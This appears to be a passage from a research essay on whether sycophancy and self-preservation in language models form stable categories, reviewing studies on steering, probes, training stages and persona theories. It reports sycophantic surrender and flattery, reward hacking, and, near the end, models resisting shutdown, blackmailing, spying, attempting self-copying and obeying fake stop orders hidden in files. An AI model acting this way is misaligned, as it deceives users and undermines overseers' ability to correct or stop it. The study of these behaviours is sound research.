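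### Moving directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They first ran the same 12,800 neutral texts through each pair of models and fitted a linear map from the activations of model A to those of model B:

*h<sub>B</sub>* ≈ *M<sub>A→B</sub>h<sub>A</sub>* + *b*

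A steering direction δ is a change in the activations. Adding δ to *h<sub>A</sub>* changes the right-hand side by *M<sub>A→B</sub>*δ, so *M<sub>A→B</sub>*δ is the direction to add in model B.

A probe needs different treatment because it turns activations into a score, *w* · *h<sub>A</sub>*. To apply it in model B, the researchers have to estimate what A's activations would have been, using a map in the other direction:

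*w* · *h<sub>A</sub>* ≈ *w* · (*M<sub>B→A</sub>h<sub>B</sub>* + *b*′) = (*M<sub>B→A</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*w*) · *h<sub>B</sub>* + constant

The probe for model B is therefore *M<sub>B→A</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*w*, where T means that the rows and columns of the matrix change places.

The table compares each transferred direction with the receiving model's own direction. For probes, it gives the percentage of the AUROC above 0.5 that the transferred direction kept. For steering, it gives the percentage of the effect that the transferred direction kept, with strengths set so that both directions changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

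| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes transferred well in every case. Steering transferred less well in 11 of the 12 cases, and its success varied much more. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By their rules, one case showed sharing for probes only, two for both probes and steering, and nine were inconclusive.

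The advantage of probes over steering is partly due to the AUROC scale. The receiving models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and near the maximum of 1, a probe can become much worse at separating two groups while its AUROC falls only slightly. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance between the groups, and by this measure they did better than steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

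Steering for truthfulness worked least well when a direction was transferred from another model into Gemma, though transfer from Qwen to Llama was hardly better. Gemma's own difference-in-means directions were poor probes, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but they still steered the model. Probes moved into Gemma with the map meant for steering directions kept at most 17% of their performance. Someone who had tried only that map might have concluded that Gemma represents these concepts differently from the other models.

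Comparing angles would also have been misleading. The sentiment directions transferred to Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-in-means direction, but they still had about 70% of its steering effect.

Truthfulness and sentiment are properties of a text, whereas sycophancy is a behavioral tendency. The study's closest example of such a tendency was a direction for "unknown", which made models more likely to say that they didn't know an answer. Transferred probes for it kept 89% to 96% of their performance. On uncertain errors, transferred steering directions increased "I don't know" replies by only 30% to 79% as much as the receiving model's own direction did. If sycophancy is similar, transferred probes should detect it more reliably than transferred steering directions reduce it, but this is a guess from one example in three models.

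Steering can also transfer badly between closely related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and applied them to other versions of the same model. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the chat version 94% as much as the chat version's own vectors did. In the 7-billion-parameter models, though, vectors from the mathematics version made the chat version worse, by about a third as much as its own vectors improved it. A failed transfer from Llama to Gemma therefore does not by itself show that the difference between families caused the failure.

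### Preferences passed on through numbers

Experiments on "subliminal learning" give more direct evidence that a trait can have parts specific to one model. A researcher tells a model that it loves owls and has it write sequences of numbers. She removes any reference to owls and fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy then names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before. The preference transfers mainly when both models start from the same weights.

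Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to a single steering vector in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the first model to love an animal shifts its activations in a certain direction, and training the second model on the first model's numbers shifts the second model's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding such a vector makes the model favour the animal, but it also changes which numbers the model chooses in ways unrelated to the animal's meaning. A copy of the model can learn the vector from those changes, but in a different model the same preference would affect the numbers differently.

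To test this, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B towards ten traits, all animal preferences or emotions. Steering generally made a model better at predicting text it had produced under the same trait. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and did not change how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary text about the traits. But steering did make two versions of OLMo better at predicting each other's output.

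A survey of favourite animals would put a Qwen model and an OLMo model that both prefer owls in the same category, and that category would help predict their answers to the next such survey. But it would be wrong to infer that, because the preference spreads between Qwen models through subliminal learning, it will also spread from Qwen to OLMo. The result may not apply to all training, since subliminal learning occurred only when the researchers trained a small set of added weights, not when they trained the whole model.

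### Whether models converge on the same representations

Findings might transfer better between model families in the future if models' internal representations are becoming more alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the claim that neural networks represent things more similarly as they grow, even when one works with text and another with images. This would suggest that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

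One common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each pair of inputs *i* and *j*, a researcher calculates how similar their activations are in model A, as a dot product *K<sub>ij</sub>*, and in model B, as *L<sub>ij</sub>*, after subtracting each model's average activation. Then

CKA = Σ *K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub>* / √(Σ *K<sub>ij</sub>*² × Σ *L<sub>ij</sub>*²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products. It compares only relations among inputs, so it needs no map between the models. Neighbour overlap, a less strict measure, is the share of an input's closest neighbours in one model that are also its closest neighbours in the other.

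How much models appear to converge depends heavily on the measure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that when researchers calibrate the two measures, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappears. A rival "Aristotelian" hypothesis therefore claims convergence only for local neighbourhoods. Two models could agree about which items are closest to each other and still disagree about the distances between items that are far apart. Shi and colleagues conclude that the Platonic hypothesis predicts a much stronger form of agreement than its main evidence, neighbour overlap, can establish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that supporters of the Platonic hypothesis may be mistaking spurious correlations for shared representations.

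Even real convergence might reflect the texts that models learned from. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped concepts related by topic, but only one, Mistral, reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. Words on the same topic often appear together in text, so according to the study, shared statistics of the training data are a better explanation for most of the models than a common, more abstract understanding. Its results don't settle the question.

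Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested how far the similarity extends through the network. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models from eight families and divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to take in a problem in similar ways and then process it differently.

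Neither figure is easy to interpret. Untrained networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high value can come from the networks' design. Late layers also prepare the output of particular tokens, and models that divide words into tokens differently may diverge there even if they reason alike. Usama and Chang found that removing shared information about correctness changed at most 5.5% of answers. But that information was weak, since a probe for it that was trained on one model and applied to another was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

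Even if the strongest version of the hypothesis were true, and all large models represented facts and users' beliefs in exactly the same way, they could still differ in sycophancy. Let a model's preference for a correct answer over a user's wrong one be *t* − *k*, where *t* is the weight it gives to its own evidence and *k* the weight it gives to the user's opinion. A model with *t* = 2 and *k* = 1 keeps the correct answer, and one with *t* = 1 and *k* = 2 gives it up. Probes for the correct answer and for the user's belief could still transfer perfectly between the two models. GPT-4o presumably had much the same concepts before and after its April 2025 update, but it flattered people far more afterwards. Evidence that models share concepts is a much stronger reason to expect that probes for those concepts will transfer than to expect that the models will act on them in the same way.

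### Common ancestry

Leaving out each model family in turn and predicting its results from the others may not show whether a category would hold for models with a different history. Today's language models share web text and post-training methods, and some have learned from other models' outputs. A category could be projectible among them because of this shared history, as Millikan thinks many kinds are, and it would then pass the test even if it failed for models without that history.

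Shared training data leaves visible traces across model families. *PhyloLM* builds family trees from models' outputs, and it correctly reconstructed the known relations among five Mistral models. It also placed OPT, Pythia and Falcon models close together. These models come from different organisations, but were each trained on a version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

Post-training may matter more for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that the tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint.

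Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since students who have never met also often choose the same tempting wrong answer.

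In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes. But it defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which creates a correlation by itself. If half of the events happened, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25. Suppose two models' forecasts were unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25, and so a variance of 0.0625. The correlation between their errors would be

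0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

Real forecasts are not random, so the right baseline for them will be different, but without a baseline, a correlation of 0.8 is not clear evidence of common ancestry. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the claim that models' creative writing is becoming uniform. Two poems about time will resemble each other partly because they share a subject, so researchers first need to know how similar unrelated writers' answers to the same prompt would be.

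Models from different families can also share a training source. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, compared sycophancy in four reasoning models and described them as belonging to three architecture families, Llama, Qwen and a Falcon hybrid. But the Llama model and both Qwen models had learned to reason from the outputs of the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Leaving out the Llama model would still leave two models trained on its teacher's outputs. For a question about reasoning habits, these three models are therefore closer to one case than to two.

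Researchers should therefore group models by shared origins, including weights, teacher models and post-training data, and hold out a whole group at a time. This is difficult with commercial models because developers seldom publish these details. Holding out groups also cannot control for origins that every available model shares. If all of them learned from web text and human approval, a finding that holds in every held-out group supports predictions about new models trained the same way. That may be enough for an engineer choosing a chatbot, but a claim about language models in general would require testing models without those shared origins.

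### Models that are not transformers

There is little evidence from models other than transformers, and most of it concerns refusal of harmful requests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found that a refusal direction from a transformer, once mapped into a Mamba-type state-space model, also controls refusal there. The effect was weaker in RWKV, another design without attention. This is good evidence that a behaviour's internal representation need not depend on attention. But developers train chatbots to refuse, often with similar examples, so the shared representation may come from similar training. The finding is also not evidence that praise and false agreement are related in the same way in Mamba as in Llama.

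Diffusion language models begin with a reply in which every token is hidden and fill it in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that refusal in these models also depends on roughly one direction. The direction had no effect in Llama 3, and they concluded that such representations depend on the architecture. However, they didn't first map the direction into Llama's internal coordinates, which differ from the diffusion model's, so it would probably have failed even if both models represented refusal in the same way. The diffusion models in the study are also built from transformer layers, so they test a different way of generating text more than a different network.

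Duszenko's study of sycophancy includes Falcon-H1R, a hybrid of transformer and Mamba components. In the tests, users described something personal and then suggested a wrong answer to a science question. One said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then proposed tidal waves as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. In the reasoning of both Falcon and the three transformers, Duszenko found sentences that made the model much more likely to accept the wrong answer, so the behaviour is not limited to pure transformers.

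The internal evidence, however, varied between models. In the Llama model, a probe recognised these sentences with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a classifier that used only the words. In Falcon, the probe reached 67.2% and the words-only classifier 75.9%. Duszenko suggests that Falcon keeps the relevant information in its Mamba components, which the probe did not read. That is possible, but the probe also did no better than the words-only classifier in one of the Qwen models (74.0% against 74.4%), which is a pure transformer. Falcon also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the other three models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training. To separate them, researchers would need to train a transformer and a state-space model with the same data and methods, then test whether flattery, false agreement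 and giving in under pressure are related in the same way in both.

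## Testing whether a category survives a change of training

A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. If flattery, false agreement and giving in under pressure form one kind, they should rise and fall together from one checkpoint to the next. Training against one of them should also weaken the others.

### Conflicting reports about base models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* recounts an early dispute about where sycophancy comes from. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behavior in large PaLM base models. But that year the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's models and found little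 or no sycophancy in the base models. Only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy to human approval, because they found that people, and models trained to predict people's ratings, often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply.

Part of the dispute comes from counting changed answers. Let *a* be a model's own answer, *x* a wrong answer that someone suggests, *p*<sub>0</sub> the probabilities before the suggestion and *p* those after it. The study defines

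lead = ln *p*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) − ln *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

push = lead − [ln *p*(*a*) − ln *p*(*x*)]

The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and *x*, the wrong answer, 20%, a lead of 1.1. Its post-trained version gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 would change the first model's answer but not the second's, although the suggestion pushed both equally.

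In the study's five model lineages, post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty. The base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Across ten comparisons of this sort on four datasets, the same suggestion had more effect on both the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining. But some of the effect is cruder than deference, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

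Surrender in conversation was largely absent from base models. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", post-trained models abandoned their answers more often than base models at every level of certainty. When the user named an alternative, OLMo-2's post-trained checkpoints abandoned every one of the answers they were most certain of. Perez and Wei measured agreement with a claim in the prompt, whereas some of the researchers who blamed post-training measured surrender in conversation.

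Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, put misleading cues in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion or an irrelevant fact, and found that four of five base models rarely followed them. OLMo-2's base model switched to the suggested wrong answer on 5.3% of the questions it could answer correctly, compared with 57.7% after instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good replies. *Locating Sycophancy* found the reverse for single prompts, where base models switched more often than the models tuned from them. The chat format probably doesn't explain the difference, because *Locating Sycophancy* tested its prompts both with and without it.

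Of the five base models, only Qwen2.5 followed the cues more often than its chat version did. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be the reason, though they could not test it. If they are right, a recent base model may be a poor example of a model without assistant training.

### How three forms of sycophancy change during training

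*Don't Blame The Preferences* applied SycEval, ELEPHANT and Perez's test of agreement with users' opinions to three open models at every stage of training. Each cell gives the percentages for the base, instruction-tuned and final models.

| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given up (SycEval) | 65.9, 53.4, 42.6 | 78.4, 60.5, 67.9 | 59.0, 50.9, 45.7 |
| Agreement with opinions (Perez) | 71.4, 91.8, 91.7 | 71.6, 79.6, 93.5 | 72.1, 84.8, 93.5 |
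| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 41.2, 76.6, 74.5 | 52.9, 83.9, 86.8 | 47.5, 74.5, 74.0 |

Surrender fell from the base model to the instruction-tuned one in all three models, while the other two forms rose. A single disposition that instruction tuning strengthens would not produce this pattern. However, larger leads may explain part of the fall, and the base models' scores are less certain because of their malformed replies.

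Later training raised all three scores in OLMo 3 and lowered all three in SmolLM3, though one of SmolLM3's scores fell by only 0.1 points. In Tülu 3, agreement with opinions rose by 8.7 points while the other two scores fell. This is weak evidence for a cluster, because if each score rose or fell at random, all three would move in the same direction in at least two of the three models about 16% of the time.

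Base models' high rates of surrender seem to contradict *Locating Sycophancy*, but the rebuttals differed. SycEval's rebuttals become more forceful and add appeals to authority, reasons and citations. This makes them more like claims in a prompt, which do sway base models, than like a bare objection.

### Rewards for approval

A homeostatic mechanism has to explain why behaviours such as praise and agreement with false claims occur together, not just why each occurs. If reward for pleasing users is that mechanism, preference training should strengthen the whole cluster, and the effect should depend on what the raters reward. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on ratings that favour praise but penalise agreement with false claims. If both behaviours still increased together, something other than the ratings would have to link them.

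In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B. The rate at which the model gave up correct answers rose from 12% to 32% at the preference stage, compared with a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval. They used multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, followed by short challenges without supporting arguments.

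The preference data did not obviously reward agreement. A language model classified 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the replies. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method, makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. The reward that best fits such labels for a reply *y* is

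ln(*p*<sub>C</sub>(*y*) / *p*<sub>R</sub>(*y*))

where *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected models give to *y*. The student therefore learns whatever distinguishes its two teachers, and the larger one gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the smaller model's replies were preferred, produced 0.6%.

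Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger teachers were usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences between the teachers. Even so, the experiment shows that preference training can increase surrender without labels that favour agreement. Human approval could still be an indirect cause if the teachers learned to give in from people's ratings. The experiment measured only surrender, so it doesn't show whether praise would also have increased.

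### A learned assistant character

In the persona selection model, the common cause is a character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. On this account, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would have given that reply.

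This works much like updating on evidence. If the model is undecided between a flatterer and an honest critic, a reply *y* to a prompt *x* changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × Pr(*y* | *x*, flatterer) / Pr(*y* | *x*, critic)

Suppose the odds that a model is a flatterer rather than a critic are 1 to 4, and a flatterer is eight times as likely as a critic to call a clumsy poem brilliant. Training on that reply would raise the odds to 2 to 1. The model should then also abandon correct answers more often, as flatterers do.

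The persona selection model also suggests a way to break the cluster. If the user had asked for exaggerated praise as a joke, the critic would have written the same reply, so the odds would not change. Researchers call training with prompts that request the unwanted behavior inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues report that training on insecure code no longer causes emergent misalignment when the prompts explicitly request such code. For sycophancy, researchers could train two copies of a model on identical false praise, one with ordinary prompts and one with prompts that ask for flattery. If the traits cluster because they belong to one character, false agreement should increase much more in the first copy.

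Some evidence from inside the model supports the idea that the character's traits come from pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and these directions still steered the finished chatbot. But the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. The researchers also defined the sycophantic character as one that agrees regardless of correctness, so their result doesn't show that one direction controls both agreement and praise.

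Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering with the sycophantic direction had less effect after DPO, while Blank and colleagues found more surrender in the same model at that stage. These results are compatible because a model's response to steering is not the same as its ordinary behaviour. But they don't both fit a simple explanation in which DPO turns one sycophantic character up or down. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It also has to explain the emergently misaligned models that often gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned.

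### Associations inherited from human text

The behaviours may also go together in models because they go together in human writing. In novels, for example, a courtier who flatters the king seldom corrects his mistakes. If this explanation is right, a base model that writes a character with one of these habits should already tend to give the character the others, whether or not the character is an AI assistant. To break the cluster, researchers could add training documents about people who flatter constantly but never give up a correct answer, and then train the model to flatter. The persona selection model leads to a similar prediction, because under it the Assistant's traits come from the same text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether later training on the Assistant's replies also changes the other characters that the model writes.

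An experiment on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task, comes close to this test. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could lead to broader misalignment, and that training on documents that cut the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated this effect. This would mean that reward hacking leads to broader misalignment only when the model has learned to associate the two.

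Documents can also create an association. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave models documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then trained them on examples that involved only five of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been given the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%. Grouping the rules in text therefore made training on some of them partly extend to the others.

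Such effects can be fragile. In another experiment, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. It chose the charter over profit 90% of the time. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched people's behaviour in psychological experiments less well than base models did, and that the gap had widened in newer models. Properties that cluster in people, and in base models that imitate them, may therefore no longer cluster in a chatbot.

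### Suppressing one form of a behaviour

Gupta and colleagues tested whether correcting for one misleading cue also corrects for others. They derived a direction for each cue, subtracted it from the model's activations, and counted how many of the answers that a cue had made wrong became correct again. In Llama, subtracting the cue's own direction restored 29.2% of these answers, another cue's direction restored 21.9%, and a random direction restored 0.8%. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. In both models, another cue's direction was roughly three-quarters as effective as the cue's own.

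The angles between directions would have been a poor guide to whether remedies transfer. Four cues whose directions were close together in Qwen had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 in Llama, where remedies transferred slightly better. All of the cues led to wrong multiple-choice answers, so the result supports grouping forms of deference to a prompt together, but not grouping deference with praise. In the pruning experiments described earlier, removing weights behind factual deference did not change how often the model gave overly positive feedback.

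Subtracting a direction is also different from training, which can change many parts of a model at once. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models that had been given particular flaws and tested a method of making their answers more consistent. The method reduced reward hacking in some of these models but increased sycophancy in others. A developer therefore can't assume that a method which suppresses one kind of bad behaviour will suppress the rest. Because the flaws were in different models, the result isn't evidence that reducing reward hacking increases sycophancy.

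### Training that sharpens a category

Training can also make a category easier to distinguish from everything else a model does. Orgad and colleagues removed more and more of the weights behind harmful answers and tracked how much general ability the model lost. If harmful answers depend on separate weights, harmful output should fall sharply before other abilities suffer. The separation was clearest in aligned models.

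In the OLMo 3 checkpoints, the separation developed gradually. After instruction tuning it depended largely on refusal, and it collapsed when Orgad and colleagues disabled the model's ability to refuse. From the DPO stage onwards, they could impair harmful answers even in a model that could no longer refuse. A version of Mistral with instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training showed no separation once they disabled refusal. They conclude that alignment training reorganises the weights, but acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they cannot easily rule out an effect of additional training in general.

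Training could make malware and hate speech easier to separate from ordinary abilities without making them share more weights with each other. To show that training made harmful answers a natural kind, researchers would have to find that removing the weights for malware reduces hate speech more in later checkpoints than in earlier ones.

### When a label changes what it describes

Hacking called the feedback between psychiatric diagnoses and patients a looping effect. If enough patients change their behaviour in response to a diagnosis, psychiatrists revise its description, and the process starts again.

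Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, argues that language models take part in such loops directly, because they both apply categories and fall under them. Beyer focuses on categories such as AI companions and virtual therapists, and argues on pragmatic grounds, without assuming that models are conscious. A loop involving sycophancy would not require a model to recognise itself in the description. If training against sycophancy tests, or articles about sycophancy in the training data, changed how new models behave, researchers would have reason to change the tests.

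Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The test questions offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, and the table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one before post-training.

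| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Some of the effect survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

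The model trained on more text about bad behaviour was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model, so negative writing about AI does not always make chatbots worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Training on text about good behaviour, however, did not prevent emergent misalignment. The study trained one model per condition and used only multiple-choice scenarios.

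The experiment is good evidence that descriptions of AI can affect an AI system's behaviour, but not that labels do. The documents described particular actions, and the main score combined sycophancy, deception, power seeking and other behaviours, so it doesn't show whether these changed together. A direct test would train one model on each of two sets of documents about the same chatbots, which flatter users or give in to them, with only one set calling them all "sycophantic". Researchers could then train both models to flatter and check whether giving in increased more in the model trained on the documents with the label. If it did, the label would have helped to create the cluster.

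As with bank runs, a kind can be real even if people influence it. Kennel clubs write a standard for each breed, and breeders use it to choose which dogs to mate. The standard changes the dogs, but a vet can still use a dog's breed to predict its adult size or its risk of hip disease. Breeding to a standard can make such predictions more reliable, because it keeps certain traits together.

Training against sycophancy could strengthen or weaken the category. If developers target flattery, false agreement and giving in to pushback together, the three may become more closely linked. If they target only the one that a popular benchmark measures, a good score on that benchmark may become less predictive of the other two.

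## Applying the whole procedure to self-preservation

Researchers have used "self-preservation" for models that ignore a shutdown request, protect their goals from retraining, copy themselves elsewhere, or only argue for their continued operation. An engineer who sees a new model do one of these will want to know whether to expect the others. She can expect them if the behaviors form a stable cluster in Slater's sense. If she hopes that training one away will remove the rest, the behaviors must meet Boyd's fuller standard.

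### What the label covers

Published definitions of self-preservation overlap but don't match. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the assigned objective. The definition used by Petri Bloom, an automated testing tool, also includes acting to maintain the model's autonomy or goals. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) describes three stages: faking agreement with a training objective to keep existing preferences, blackmail and espionage under threat of replacement, and protecting other models from shutdown. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the term in an unrelated sense, to mean a model's ability to keep old skills while learning new ones.

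Even for shutdown alone, researchers define resistance differently. The scoring rules in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) count pleading against a shutdown or asking to postpone it as resistance, but not offering to finish tasks or write a handover. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) also counts any further work on the task after an order to stop. A model that quietly runs one more command after that order would fail the *ShutdownMod* test but might pass the first paper's.

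Shutdown stops a model from running, while retraining can change its goal. Suppose a model's goal is to keep a hospital's records accurate. If it acted only for the sake of the records, it would accept being replaced by another program with the same goal, but it would resist being retrained to write advertisements because that would end its work on the records. If it acted only to keep running, it would resist the replacement and accept the retraining.

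Resistance to shutdown during a task is therefore a weak reason to expect a model to resist retraining, unless there is separate evidence that it has goals that outlast the task. A model could copy itself either to finish the task or to protect such goals, but copying also takes technical skill. A model may also argue against being shut down and still accept the decision, as an employee might contest a redundancy but leave on the agreed date.

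### What the tests have found

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave 13 models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Claude and Gemini models almost always complied in an earlier round. Such large differences between developers suggest that the behaviour depends on training and doesn't come automatically with capability.

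Biyani and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. They inserted orders to stop into recordings of coding work and gave each model a way to check that an order was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, the seven models disobeyed 0.8% of orders on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but its rate on SWE-bench was 0.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

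In a smaller set of trials without the option to check whether an order was genuine, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench was 23.0% instead of 0%, and Qwen's was 47.5%. A model that can't check has a reason to ignore the order that is unrelated to survival. Models can also obey fake orders. When the researchers hid some in the files that models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Qwen for none. A low resistance score may therefore reflect a readiness to obey anyone.

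Blackmail is the best-known result. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, where a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Chin reports that most of the models resorted to blackmail, espionage or something similar in at least some tests, after the researchers had removed less harmful options. Telling the models not to do this made it less common but didn't eliminate it. Lynch and colleagues had not seen it in real use. Counting blackmail and espionage together makes it harder to tell whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, because a model might spy only to achieve its goal.

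There is less evidence about self-copying. According to Chin, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests in which it had a strongly worded goal and found messages about its imminent replacement. Apollo Research, which ran the tests, said they measured what o1 could do, not what it was inclined to do.

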